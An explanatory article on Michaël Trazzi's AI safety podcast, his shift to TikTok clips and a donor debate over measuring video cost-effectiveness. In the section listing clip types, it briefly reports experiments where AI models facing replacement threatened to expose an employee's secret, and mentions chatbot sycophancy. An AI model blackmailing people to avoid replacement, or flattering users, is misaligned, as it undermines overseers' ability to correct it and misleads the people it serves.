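# The Inside View podcast's format: long interviews, YouTube clips and short-form video

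## Long interviews for people close to the field, 2021 to 2024

*The Inside View* is Michaël Trazzi's interview show about AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Trazzi makes videos for a living and has also worked as a contract machine-learning engineer. The show started with long conversations, often one to three hours, which he published as video, audio and text. In 2025 he turned to short vertical clips for people who had never heard of AI safety.

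In the episode notes for *The Inside View*, Trazzi names Connor Leahy as the first guest. Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained large language models and gave them away. His episode is numbered 2 and has no date. Episode 3, with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, must date from 2021 or later, because he and Trazzi discuss how fast a programmer had copied DALL-E, the image generator OpenAI announced in January 2021. This is consistent with the podcast starting in 2021, but the exact day is unconfirmed.

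The name comes from forecasting. In the definition Trazzi quotes on the show's website, someone taking the inside view predicts from the details of the problem at hand, while someone taking the outside view predicts from how similar past cases went. With AI, taking the outside view might mean checking how often earlier warnings about new technologies came true, and taking the inside view means examining how engineers train AI systems and where exactly that could go wrong. Trazzi wanted "a place where people discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI", meaning the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

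That aim allowed for guests who disagreed with Trazzi. The neuroscientist Blake Richards argued that "artificial general intelligence" is not a coherent concept, and the philosopher Raphaël Millière argued against the view that making models bigger is enough. Trazzi also interviewed Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause in AI development, for an hour and forty minutes. In the notes to an episode with the computer scientist Breandan Considine, Trazzi explained that he disagreed with many of his guest's assumptions and invited such people so that the AI community could talk and coordinate better. In *All of Michaël Trazzi's Comments + Replies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, he asks readers not to quote one guest's probabilities, which he calls armchair forecasting. He says he wants guests to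 share intuitions without having to be extra careful.

The early episodes covered topics as varied as brain-computer interfaces, NFTs and a home-built computer that cost €25,000. From 2022 most guests worked on AI or on AI alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Little in these conversations was for beginners. The outline of a 2024 episode with Hubinger has a heading on whether fine-tuning is "A Simple Modification For Gradient Descent To Make", which makes sense only to someone who knows how neural networks learn. In episode 3, Trazzi explained who Paul Christiano was for anyone new to alignment, but added that most listeners weren't new to it.

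### How an episode came together

Trazzi had no staff, so he prepared the questions, recorded the conversations remotely or in person, edited them and published the transcripts himself. Episodes often opened with about a minute of highlights, and their descriptions listed timestamps. He released the video on YouTube and the audio on podcast apps.

Some interviews also had a forum post of selected quotes. The second Leahy interview runs well past two and a half hours, with questions from Twitter starting only at 2:43:58. Trazzi split its transcript into 74 sub-sections and posted a page of quotes on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, under headings such as "Where Conjecture Fits in the AI Alignment Landscape" (Conjecture was Leahy's new company). Someone who read the quotes and looked up their context in the transcript, without playing the recording, wouldn't be included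 in the view counts.

Readers found typos in one transcript, and Trazzi apologised and blamed the AI that had generated it. In another thread, about a survey of AI researchers, a commenter caught errors in the figures, and Trazzi referred anyone who needed exact numbers to the survey team's write-up.

The best-documented example of how much Trazzi cut is his interview with Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist who is relaxed about AI risk by the standards of this show. Bach had recently debated Leahy, and Trazzi thought that debate was too short. Trazzi evidently kept most of the conversation, since he reports recording for over three hours and Bach's closing message begins at 2 hours 50 minutes in the published version. Paying supporters had received a raw version about three weeks earlier, so the two versions differed, though perhaps only slightly.

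The long interviews are nearly whole but not unedited, and some were edited more heavily than others. The 33-minute episode with Jeffrey Ladish, on AI and cyberwarfare, began as a live audio discussion on Twitter. Trazzi remastered it a year later and cut parts "to make it enjoyable to watch". During the two-hour interview with Considine, the camera battery died, and Trazzi filled some of the missing footage with AI-generated video, with Considine's consent. The conversation itself was real.

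Trazzi did not always ask the questions. Alan Chan, a doctoral student and friend of the show, interviewed Christoph Schuhmann of the open-data group LAION. A conversation with Emil Wallner, who runs a company that colours black-and-white photographs, opens with a segment called "this is not a podcast". The two friends had been discussing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, every day, so Trazzi recorded one of those talks and then confronted Wallner about AI risk. An hour in, they switched roles, with Wallner asking the questions. Trazzi released the recording, which runs for 1 hour 43 minutes, in the same feed as the show's other episodes.

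### How many people watched, and for how long

In early 2024 Trazzi asked for donations on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects and discuss them in public, and he gave his numbers there. Most episodes, wrote Trazzi (2024), drew 500 to 1,000 audio plays, where a play means a download or someone listening for more than a minute. Three had done much better:

| Guest | Audio plays | YouTube views |
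|---|---|---|
| Joscha Bach | 3,000 | 35,000 |
| Robert Miles | 1,300 | 35,000 |
| Connor Leahy | 1,200 | 16,000 |

Miles was already a well-known YouTuber on AI safety. Trazzi reported these figures himself, and they cover only his best episodes. His five scripted explainers had between 1,000 and 5,000 views each. Sixteen supporters on Patreon, a site for monthly donations, gave him a total of about $100 a month, far less than the show cost to make.

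Watch percentage measures the average share of a video's length that a viewer watches, whereas a view records only that somebody started the video. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025) used 33% as a rule of thumb for creators who had sent no data. Trazzi replied in the comments that this was about three times too high for podcasts. He wrote that his own most viewed podcasts averaged 12%, compared with roughly 40% for a good twelve-minute video of his with 40,000 views.

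For a three-hour interview, 12% comes to about 22 minutes. Very different audiences could produce that average. Everybody might have left after 22 minutes, or one viewer in ten might have stayed to the end while the other nine left after four minutes. Thousands of people would have heard a whole argument in the second case, but none in the first.

A very long video can still accumulate many hours of viewing when people watch only a small percentage of it. If the Bach interview's watch percentage was near Trazzi's 12%, its 35,000 views add up to roughly 12,000 hours. The twelve-minute video comes to about 3,200 hours, despite having more views and more than three times the watch percentage. People who measure outreach disagree about whether an hour spread over three people is worth as much as an hour from one person.

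### The plan for 52 videos

Trazzi proposed on Manifund to make one explainer or podcast about alignment every week for a year, 52 in all, for $40,000. That budget, about $770 a video, had to cover his salary and taxes, travel to interviews and some outside help. The minimum funding was $500. If he raised less than the full amount, he would make fewer videos. Half the money would pay for 26, mostly with remote guests.

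The pace seemed plausible given his recent output. Trazzi counted 49 explainers and podcasts in 2023, and five in the six weeks before he wrote, which extrapolates to 43 a year. The 2023 total was raised by a "one video a day" challenge that July, when he published interviews that included several with researchers presenting at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. He acknowledged that he tends to underestimate how long a good video takes and then has to lower his target.

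An early record of his Manifund account, michaeltrazzi, lists seven donations to the project, ranging from $10 to $5,000. They total $8,022, about a fifth of the goal, and he withdrew all of it. By his own formula, that was enough for ten videos.

Later donations are harder to categorize. Trazzi's profile lists three gifts of $500 from his own account to the project, which hardly count as outside support. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research-training programme MATS, wrote on the project's page about covering the minimal costs of a documentary on SB 1047, a California AI bill. Trazzi's accounts for that film include about $4,000 from a Kidd grant to "another project", presumably this one. If so, some of the money donors gave for 52 videos went into the documentary.

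Trazzi delivered more than ten videos. His August 2024 update lists a popular video called "2024: the age of AGI" in March, an edited interview with the Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez in April, and 23 videos in May and June, when he was again trying to upload daily. With an interview he was about to publish, the total is 26, half of the full target on a fifth of the full budget. The list covers only what he called his main updates, so the true count may be higher. His final report on the project consists of the words "closing project".

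Few of those videos were long interviews, even though this was a year before Trazzi's TikTok clips. Of the 23 daily uploads, eight were walkthroughs of research papers and four were animated explainers. Others included a series in which he talked to an AI therapist for seven days, advice on mental health for people working on AI risk, and his take on an essay about the near future of AI. He counted one interview, with Nathan Labenz, host of *The Cognitive Revolution*, and released it together with an episode of Labenz's show. Other people had asked the questions in the Perez interview.

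Donors worried about reach from the beginning. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund who later co-wrote the cost-effectiveness estimate with Abramovitch, gave a token amount to push the project over its minimum. He liked the guests and, at a glance, the production, but admitted he hadn't listened much. He worried about the "low-ish view counts on Youtube" and didn't know whether the videos had helped anyone. He asked for more testimonials.

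Cameron Holmes, a Patreon supporter from the start, had listened to or watched most episodes and wrote that the show "really helped introduce me (an outsider) to AI alignment". Kunvar Thaman, who gave $500, had listened to a lot of episodes and recommended many of them to others. He thought the show was most useful to people early in an AI safety career, and he attributed its low YouTube numbers to marketing. Wallner also praised the show, though he had been a guest on it twice.

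Only Holmes says there that the show brought him in from outside. In 2025, Trazzi contested the low quality score that Abramovitch and Austin had given his channel. He wrote that quite a few people from programmes like MATS or from AI safety organisations had told him over the years that they discovered the field through the podcast, though he called this anecdotal. His evidence is second-hand and has no count, and people who found the show useless had little reason to tell its host. I still wouldn't dismiss it, because the field was small. If even a handful of researchers entered it through a show with a thousand listeners an episode, that would be a good return on $100 a month. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a former guest, guessed in the same thread that many of the channel's viewers already cared about AI safety. That would make them a valuable audience,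 but it would also mean the channel had fewer newcomers to bring into the field.

Trazzi had his own doubts about small shows. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he asked whether anyone had compared funding new podcasts with persuading mainstream hosts to cover the subject. Lex Fridman, a popular interviewer, had already hosted the philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom. Trazzi guessed that Fridman reached one to ten million people an episode, and that $20,000 to $100,000 might be enough incentive for him to invite more such guests. Even one million people is nearly thirty times the Bach interview's views.

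As of June 2026, the newest episode in Trazzi's audio feed for *The Inside View* was a long interview with Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, on whether language models know what they are and what situation they are in. It came out on 23 August 2024 and lasts 2 hours 16 minutes. Any later interview released only on YouTube wouldn't appear in the feed. Trazzi had planned to fly to San Francisco in September 2024, record more interviews in person and spend the following months editing them, but he spent September and October filming the SB 1047 documentary instead.

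## From filmed interviews to daily vertical clips, 2022 to September 2025

Between June 2022 and July 2025, Trazzi filmed and edited about 20 short-form videos on subjects such as AI policy and protests. In the summer of 2025 he tried to publish one TikTok a day and ran out of his own videos. As he explained in a comment under *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a post he wrote that September, he then used clips from other people's interviews to keep posting. The clips reached far more people than his own footage had, so he switched to them.

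The switch probably took a few weeks. In the thread under his and Austin's cost-effectiveness estimate, Marcus Abramovitch dates the first TikTok to 15 June 2025. Even if Trazzi had saved all 20 videos for TikTok, posting one a day would have used them up by early July. The four weeks of statistics he showed donors start on 14 July.

Most of the successful clips therefore had no connection to *The Inside View* except that Trazzi posted them. He planned to use speakers who were already famous, at least in the AI world: Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Tristan Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky. A high view count for a clip of Altman, who runs OpenAI, is no evidence that TikTok users wanted to watch Trazzi's own interviews. Trazzi thought it was unfair to compare his clips with original work of any length.

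### A day of clipping

After Abramovitch doubted that the work was a full-time job, Trazzi described it in a post on Manifund. He spent five to six hours a day going through podcasts to find the best moments, most of which he never posted. Editing and uploading took another two to three hours. He had to fit horizontal footage into a vertical frame by rescaling it, moving it or changing the background. He also tried several captions, corrected the subtitles, repaired the sound, sharpened the picture, uploaded the result to each platform and checked it on different devices.

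One to three posts therefore took seven to nine hours in total. Trazzi cut three to five clips a day and published only the best, because he believed TikTok favours accounts that post no more than three times a day. He also tried to post soon after a source interview appeared, when he expected the platforms to promote it most.

Of his ten most successful TikTok clips, four ran for less than a minute, two for one to two minutes, two for two to three and two for three to four. He found that clips of 10 to 20 seconds rarely got many views. In a three-minute clip, the speaker has to make a complete point without the rest of the interview, which may be why finding clips took up most of the day.

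### Three kinds of content

When donors asked what messages he wanted to spread, Trazzi (2025), in *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok*, sorted his clips into three kinds and gave examples with their views:

| Kind | Example | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Fully about AI safety | Tristan Harris on Anthropic's blackmail results | 176,000 |
| Fully about AI safety | Daniel Kokotajlo on fast takeoff | 55,000 |
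| Partly about AI safety | Ilya Sutskever on AI doing all human jobs | 156,000 |
| Partly about AI safety | Sam Altman on sycophancy | 400,000 |
| "AI is a big deal" | Sam Altman on ChatGPT logs in lawsuits | 600,000 |

The blackmail results come from experiments in which AI models, facing replacement in a made-up company, threatened to expose an employee's secret. Fast takeoff is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Sycophancy is a chatbot's habit of flattering its users. The last clip, in which Altman says that chats with ChatGPT wouldn't stay private in a lawsuit, isn't about safety in this sense. Trazzi used such videos to draw in viewers. His first priority was content entirely about safety that could still reach many people. Clips partly about safety came second, and he used general ones only sometimes.

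The views ran in roughly the opposite order. The five examples add up to about 1.39 million, slightly more than the 1.3 million Trazzi reported for all his TikTok and YouTube videos in the four weeks to 10 August, presumably because he recorded the numbers at different times. If so, a handful of clips brought in nearly all the views. The two that were fully about safety account for only a sixth of the examples' total. Nathan Metzger, a commenter on Manifund who supported the project, complained that some of the most watched clips hardly touched on AI safety. Still, a clip summarizing a safety experiment got 176,000 views, five times as many as Trazzi's most popular podcast episodes got on YouTube.

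### From the feed to a link, or to another clip

Trazzi drew donors a diagram of what should happen after someone saw a clip. About 50,000 viewers, or 3 to 4%, had liked, shared, commented or followed, and he expected TikTok to show them more of his videos. About 0.5% of viewers had opened his profile, for some 5,000 visits. Visitors would find three pinned videos there and, eventually, a link to a site such as aisafety.com, which lists ways to learn about the field or work in it.

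In August 2025 that path stopped at the profile, because Trazzi didn't yet have a clickable link. The pinned videos had 4,000 views from the 5,000 visits, and he concluded that a large fraction of visitors watched one. The fraction could be much smaller, because if each viewer watched all three pinned videos, the 4,000 views came from about 1,300 people.

Metzger also pointed out that none of the clips had a call to action. Trazzi had left it out on purpose because he thought a request at the end would make people leave instead of rewatching the clip, and that TikTok would then show it to fewer people. Such requests are also less common on TikTok than on YouTube. He suggested putting a strong call to action in one of the pinned videos instead.

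A month later he praised a creator who had done the reverse. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations published a video made solely to get viewers to email their representatives about AI risk. According to *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, it led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. TikTok viewers would surely respond less often, but even a hundredth of that rate would have produced 1,250 emails from the five million views Trazzi had by early September. He may have been right that requests would have kept the clips from reaching five million views, but he could have tested this at little risk by adding a request to one clip a week.

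Trazzi cared less about links than his diagram implied. He put more weight on what he called progressive exposure. He argued that most people who end up working on AI safety had already come across it several times in different places, so a clip can matter even to someone who never clicks a link. Matt Brooks, commenting on Abramovitch and Austin, made a similar argument about recommendations. He thought practically nobody acts on a single video, even a good 30-minute one, but that watching a one-minute clip steers a person's feed towards more videos on the subject, including other people's.

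As an example, Trazzi described how he came to understand *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the near future of AI by Kokotajlo and others. He listened to a podcast interview with two of its authors, read the scenario, watched two YouTube videos about it, and finally absorbed the main points while cutting clips from Kokotajlo's interviews. This is a good argument for repetition but a weak one for TikTok, because Trazzi set out to learn about the scenario and the only short clips involved were the ones he made himself. Someone scrolling through a feed might see one clip and never come across the subject again. Austin Chen noted in the cost-effectiveness thread that creators have no data on whether the same person watched several of their videos, so Trazzi couldn't easily check how many people saw more than one of his clips.

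He gave Alice Blair, who had left MIT to become a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, as an example of the sort of person he hoped to reach. Blair replied under *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok* that TikTok couldn't have reached her, since she had never used it and had been reading LessWrong well before she heard of TikTok. She suspected that many of the most driven people avoid such apps altogether.

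Trazzi answered that people like that are hard to reach with any video, and that a friend who does watch clips might bring up the subject at lunch. He also recalled the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel saying that 30% of his show's growth came from short-form video. But in Michigan Public's *The clipping economy* (2026), the podcast host Ed Elson describes strangers who recognised him in the street and told him they loved the clips but didn't listen to his podcast.

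Cameron Holmes, the Patreon supporter who had credited the podcast with introducing him to alignment, thought Trazzi was aiming at the wrong result. Holmes expected more of the benefit to come from public awareness than from recruits. He guessed that 10,000 people who knew enough about AI safety to consider it when voting might be worth about as much as one more person working on it full time. On that view, how much viewers remember matters more than the fact that Blair never used TikTok.

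### The August 2025 grant

Trazzi announced his proposal, "Grow An AI Safety Tiktok Channel To Reach Ten Million People", on 11 August 2025. He asked for $40,000 to pay for his own time, at $2,000 a week for 20 weeks. If he raised less, he would work fewer weeks. He later lowered the goal to $29,700, saying that he would have other funding once the Manifund money ran out. The donations listed on his Manifund profile add up to that amount, enough for almost 15 weeks.

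His main argument was that AI safety outreach neglected TikTok. He wrote that most outreach on video was for people who watch long YouTube videos, while TikTok had 150 million active users in the United States and Britain. He wanted to reach young people in particular, though his own statistics soon showed a mostly older audience. The neglect has eased since then. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were approaching established creators, including Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on TikTok about using AI.

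His targets for the end of the year were 15,000 followers and either 6.5 million views, if he maintained the previous four weeks' average of 325,000 a week, or 10 million, if he maintained the last two weeks' average of 500,000. These figures correct an arithmetic error that had put his first projections off by a factor of two.

By Trazzi's own count, the videos had 2.6 million views between 10 and 23 August and another 2.4 million between 24 August and 7 September, half of them on YouTube. He wrote that he was "on track" for the best case, but 5 million views in four weeks is 1.25 million a week, two and a half times the best case. His TikTok followers grew from about 2,000 to 18,000.

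Much of this came from one video, a clip of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, talking about what AI would do in the next year or two. It had 1.2 million of the first 2.6 million views. Without it, the total for the first two weeks is 1.4 million, still well above the best case. The clip accounted for a larger share of new followers than of views. Trazzi later said 11,000 people followed him after it, roughly two thirds of everyone he had gained by 7 September. The clips he highlighted from the second period had fewer views. The most viewed, about workers who cannot retrain once AI takes all the jobs, had 300,000 across the two platforms.

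Four weeks at $2,000 a week is $8,000, so the 5 million views cost about $1.60 per 1,000. Trazzi had forecast $4 at best, which he compared with $5 to $15 for TikTok advertising. The $1.60 figure excludes the weeks he worked unpaid before the grant, which Abramovitch later insisted on counting.

It's also a price for views, which require little watching. Since 31 March 2025, YouTube has counted a view every time a Short starts or replays, with no minimum watching time. The change brought its counting into line with TikTok's and Instagram's, according to *'Views May Be Higher'* (Shibu, 2025). Someone who lets a clip play three times adds three views. Nobody knows how many people the 5 million views represent, despite the title of the proposal.

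Trazzi said that some weeks might have few good interviews to cut, and that a platform might stop promoting his videos. If that happened, he would start a new account or move to another platform. He planned to post on Instagram soon, but Digiday's *The case for and against clipping* reported that by spring 2026 Instagram was starting to crack down on accounts that re-upload content.

### Was it worth $2,000 a week?

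Abramovitch asked whether posting one to three clips a day required a six-figure salary. Another commenter worked out that donors would be paying $100 to $300 per clip. Trazzi had based his rate on what he could earn as a machine-learning engineer in France. He also had a reason not to go lower, because he had recently worked eight or nine months on the SB 1047 documentary and paid himself for about two of them.

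Abramovitch wasn't persuaded. He replied that charities shouldn't have to match the most a person could earn elsewhere, and that people tend to overestimate that amount. He was "pretty confident" he could get four to five times the impact for the same money by hiring students, or people in poorer countries who cared about AI safety. He apologised for singling Trazzi out, since he had the same complaint about many AI safety projects.

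Trazzi answered that a cheaper replacement would have to start from nothing. Donors would pay for a month or two of low view counts, with a high chance that the new channel never took off, and would need someone willing to persist through that period on a fifth of the pay. The work also requires knowledge of AI and skill in short-form editing, which he had rarely found together. He had tried to explain AI to video editors with 10 to 20 years' experience and short-form editing to people who knew AI, and he thought either group would need at least a month of mentoring. He withdrew the comparison with engineering salaries and said instead that AI safety organisations already paid him this rate for video work.

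Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species and gave the project $1,000 twice, took Trazzi's side. He ranked Trazzi in the top five of perhaps 100 people he had talked to in effective altruism who worked on media or wanted to. He argued that small differences in skill matter a lot because a video 10% better than its competitors may get ten times the views. Abramovitch still thought the average effective altruist with an interest in the topic could do the work. A month later, though, Spartz explained under the cost-effectiveness estimate that he had decided against making short-form video himself because its creators have so little influence over what their viewers do.

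Abramovitch's claim can be checked against market rates. Companies and influencers typically pay freelancers, known as clippers, $1 to $5 per 1,000 views, according to Digiday's *WTF is clipping?* (2025). Michigan Public found offers of 50 cents, $1 and $25. At Digiday's rates, Trazzi's 5 million views would have cost $5,000 to $25,000, so the $8,000 he spent was near the low end. A replacement four or five times cheaper would have had to charge 32 to 40 cents per 1,000 views, less than any of these offers. But when Abramovitch made his claim, the only figure available was Trazzi's forecast of $4 per 1,000. Four or five times cheaper than that is 80 cents to $1, which some clippers accept.

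The same reports support Abramovitch on who can do the work. One organiser of thousands of clippers put their average age between 16 and 24, and a college freshman near Chicago said he made around $4,000 a month, about half of Trazzi's rate. But clippers paid by the view have a strong incentive to choose the most provocative moment, so a donor who wanted accurate clips about AI safety would have to pay someone to check them. The advantage of per-view pay is that donors spend almost nothing on a clip nobody watches, whereas they owe a weekly salary regardless of views.

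Some donors shared the doubts but still gave money. Jesse Richardson contributed a small amount despite qualms about the salary. Neel Nanda wasn't confident that the project was a good idea, but he thought it was plausible and worth learning more about, and he funded another month.

Chen, who also gave a small amount, suspected that effective altruists should pay people a lot more. He was more worried about the clips, and asked, "how much do you get to shape the narrative if you're curating vs creating?" Trazzi conceded that anyone who wants to shape the narrative profoundly has to make original work. He saw his job as amplifying people who had something important to say but hadn't looked for the three minutes of an interview that would work on TikTok.

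A clipper has some influence over the message, since he decides which three minutes a million people see. Trazzi could put a warning from Harris in front of people who would never have found the full interview, but he couldn't make Schmidt define a term, answer an objection or ask viewers to do anything. In September he wrote that he was mostly, but not always fully, aligned with the clips he posted.

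## What the clips were worth: the dispute of September 2025

On 12 September 2025, a month into the grant, Abramovitch and Austin ranked ten AI safety video channels by how much worthwhile viewing each dollar had bought. Two of the ten were Trazzi's: his TikTok account and his YouTube channel. Donors to global health can compare charities by years of healthy life per dollar, and the two evaluators wanted something similar for AI safety. They proposed the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM:

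QAVM = views × video length × watch percentage × Qa × Qf × Qm

They then divided by the channel's cost. The first three terms multiply out to viewer-minutes, which anyone with access to a channel's statistics can check. The other three are judgements:

- Qa scores the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1, and someone richer, more influential or at a turning point in their career counts for more. Most audiences should score between 1 and 10, though a video watched only by the US president might get a billion.
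- Qf scores fidelity, meaning how well the message comes across and how important it is. The reference is an average Robert Miles video. If you would give up five minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, that video gets 0.2.
- Qm runs from −1 to 1 and scores how far the evaluator agrees with the message. Someone who wants AI to slow down would give −1 to a video in favour of speeding it up.

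Good channels delivered 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar before any adjustment, and YouTube advertising would buy about 8. Abramovitch did the scoring, and his three Q terms came to 0.1 for Trazzi's TikTok, 0.2 for Trazzi's YouTube channel and 12 for Miles.

Abramovitch concluded that the best value came from channels that earn money and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes, rather than from long podcasts or short-form video. But one of his two top channels, *The Cognitive Revolution*, is a long interview podcast. He subtracted its income from its costs, which reduced the cost he counted from $750,000 to $250,000 and tripled its value per dollar. The ranking is therefore weak evidence against long interviews.

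### The missing minutes

Trazzi replied within a day that the estimate of his viewer-minutes was ten times too low. Abramovitch had asked him for the number in a private message, Trazzi had sent view counts, and Abramovitch had multiplied those by an average length and a guessed watch percentage. TikTok offers no easy way to see total watch time, so Trazzi later added it up by hand. In the thread under Abramovitch and Austin's post, he reported a total of 4.15 million minutes for 15 June to 10 September.

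Trazzi disputed the figure of 18 per dollar. His comments call it QAVM in one place and viewer-minutes in another, but only viewer-minutes makes sense. At the original cost estimate of $24,000, 18 per dollar comes to about 430,000 minutes, a tenth of Trazzi's count. If the 18 had already included the quality score of 0.1, the total before adjustment would have been about 4.3 million minutes, which matches his count, and he would have had nothing to correct.

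Michael Dickens, a commenter, calculated from the same spreadsheet that the TikTok account got 217 views per dollar. At that rate, 18 minutes of watch time per dollar would average about five seconds per view. Trazzi's total gives about 48 seconds per view, if both men were counting the same clips. The higher figure is much more plausible for an account that got most of its watch time from clips longer than a minute.

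Abramovitch had the better argument about cost. Trazzi wanted to count only the four weeks he had worked on the grant, or $8,000. Abramovitch answered that the cost should be $26,000, even higher than his first estimate, because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and valued his time at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch had counted unpaid time as a cost for every creator, since otherwise they could improve their results by not paying themselves for a while. Trazzi's 4.15 million minutes cover the same 13 weeks, so dividing them by four weeks' pay would make no sense. Trazzi told Abramovitch to go ahead and use $26,000, which gives 160 viewer-minutes per dollar.

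The estimates for other channels had errors too. The Future of Life Institute's podcast was credited with all 17 million views of the institute's YouTube channel, but by Trazzi's count the podcast had about one million. Miles wrote that he had received around $300,000, not $1 million, and that the estimate left out his popular videos for the channel Computerphile. He thought it understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. Chen had also written that he was more confident in the relative rankings than in what one QAVM is worth, but corrections this large put the rankings in doubt too.

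Abramovitch had questioned Trazzi's pay in August, and he admitted a bias against projects he sees as free-spending. He denied adjusting the scores to make Trazzi look worse and said he had planned the comparison before Trazzi asked for the grant. His co-author had donated to that grant, so any biases the two had were not all against Trazzi.

### A tenfold difference in quality

Trazzi also proposed a new score for his own work on TikTok, 3 × 0.45 × 0.75, or about 1, compared with Abramovitch's 0.1. He had first proposed a score twice as high.

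| Viewer-minutes per dollar | Quality score | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (Abramovitch's estimate) | 0.1 (Abramovitch) | about 2 |
| 160 (Trazzi's count) | 0.1 (Abramovitch) | 16 |
| 160 (Trazzi's count) | 1 (Trazzi, revised) | about 160 |
| 160 (Trazzi's count) | 2 (Trazzi, first attempt) | about 320 |

With the minutes and the cost settled, the clips yield either 16 or 160 QAVM per dollar, depending only on the quality score. The higher figure would put them among the good channels, while the lower would put them below a Super Bowl advertisement, which Abramovitch estimated at 24 after adjusting only for audience.

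Most of that gap comes from the fidelity scores. Abramovitch gave the TikTok audience 2 and fidelity 0.1, which implies a message score of about 0.5. Trazzi's audience and message scores are each 1.5 times Abramovitch's, but his fidelity score is 4.5 times as high. Abramovitch thought that clips reposted from other people's podcasts don't get a message across very well. Trazzi scored his ten most successful clips individually and weighted the scores by minutes watched. He argued that the speakers make their case in their own words, and that a good three-minute excerpt is crisper than the average podcast minute.

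That method first gave Trazzi a fidelity score of 0.9, nearly as high as Miles's. Neel Nanda struggled to imagine such a score for anything on TikTok. He pictured people idly scrolling, watching part of a clip and moving on, too absorbed in scrolling to engage properly even when something interested them. Trazzi then noticed that Abramovitch had given *The Cognitive Revolution* only 0.5. He didn't want to claim that a clip had higher fidelity than that show, so he halved all his fidelity scores and wrote that Nanda had been right.

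Halving the scores brought Trazzi's scale into line with Abramovitch's, but it doesn't fully answer Nanda's objection. A score of 0.45 still makes the average minute on TikTok worth 90% of a minute of *The Cognitive Revolution*, whose listeners chose the show. Anyone who accepts Nanda's description of the scrolling viewer should give TikTok a lower score. Nanda had said earlier in the thread that an overall 0.1 for TikTok might be reasonable.

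The score for the YouTube channel is harder to defend. Trazzi proposed 6 × 0.45 × 1 = 2.7 for his long-form videos, over 13 times Abramovitch's 0.2. *The Cognitive Revolution* had republished Trazzi's interview with Owain Evans, and he asked how its content could then be 12 times better than his. Nanda agreed that 0.2 was unreasonable. Abramovitch's complaint about reposted clips doesn't apply to interviews Trazzi conducted himself, but the channel also had the clips by then, which may have lowered the score.

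### One interview against three months of clips

A 174-minute interview with 35,000 views, about the size of Trazzi's most popular one, would collect about 730,000 viewer-minutes at his 12% watch percentage for podcasts. That's over a sixth of what the clips collected in 13 weeks, from less than 1% as many views.

If Trazzi charged $2,000 for a seven-day week, such an interview would at least match the clips' 160 minutes per dollar if it took him about 16 days or less. Adjusting for quality would then put the interview ahead on either man's scores, since Abramovitch rated the YouTube channel twice as high as the TikTok account and Trazzi rated it 2.7 times as high. But this is one of his best results. Most of his episodes had much smaller audiences, and nobody can plan a hit, whereas the clips had many chances to produce one.

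### First minutes and later ones

A metric based on minutes counts one person watching for an hour the same as 60 people watching for a minute each. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, would rather have 100 million people see a two-minute introduction than 4 million see an hour-long deep dive, because speakers put the most important things first. He added that short-form video's poor result fell "pretty directly out of the metric you chose".

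Abramovitch replied that he might agree about those numbers, but that he would take 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over the 100 million. The short video produces 200 million minutes of viewing. The long one produces 240 million at the audience size where he might prefer the short one, and 300 to 360 million at the sizes where he would prefer the long one. His preferences therefore imply that a minute of the short video is worth roughly 1.2 to 1.8 times a minute of the long one, which helps the clips but is far too little to close a tenfold gap.

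Dickens thought the value of extra minutes falls much faster, and that the hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36. *The Inside View* had 7. Ranking by views overcorrects, because it counts someone who swipes past a clip after two seconds the same as someone who watches a whole documentary.

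As a compromise, he also ranked the channels by the geometric mean of views and viewer-minutes per dollar, which put the clips fifth. But he did this before Trazzi corrected the clips' viewer-minutes from 18 per dollar to 160. With the corrected figure, and the other channels unchanged, the clips rank first. Their low rank in the original comparison therefore depended on the undercounted minutes and the low quality score, and people who reject that score have little reason to think the clips were a poor way to buy attention.

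### What attention leads to

Viewer-minutes measure attention, which may be the wrong thing for donors to pay for. A commenter called lilly compared them to the number of bednets a charity hands out, when donors care about cases of malaria averted. Abramovitch agreed that he ultimately wanted career changes, protests and letters to governments, and he used this to defend his metric, asking Dickens when a video lasting a minute or less had ever led him to take action.

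Spartz backed his doubts about short-form creators' influence with market prices. Advertisers and sponsors, he wrote, pay 10 to 100 times less for a short-form view than for a long-form one. Part of that difference comes from viewing time, since someone who watches 40% of a 12-minute video stays for almost five minutes, about six times as long as Trazzi's average TikTok viewer. Per minute, short-form video sells for roughly 2 to 17 times less. A minute of Trazzi's clips is worth 24 times less than a minute of *The Cognitive Revolution* by Abramovitch's scores, a wider gap than the market's. By Trazzi's revised score, it is worth 2.4 times less, near the low end of the market range. Sponsors are paying for sales, though, and changing someone's mind about AI may work differently.

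Matt Brooks doubted that long videos lead to action either. He would rather have 20 million people watch 25 seconds of Trazzi's clips than half a million watch 30 minutes of *The Cognitive Revolution*, although the second would add up to almost twice as many minutes watched. He suspected that many of that show's viewers are already doing something about AI or watch for entertainment.

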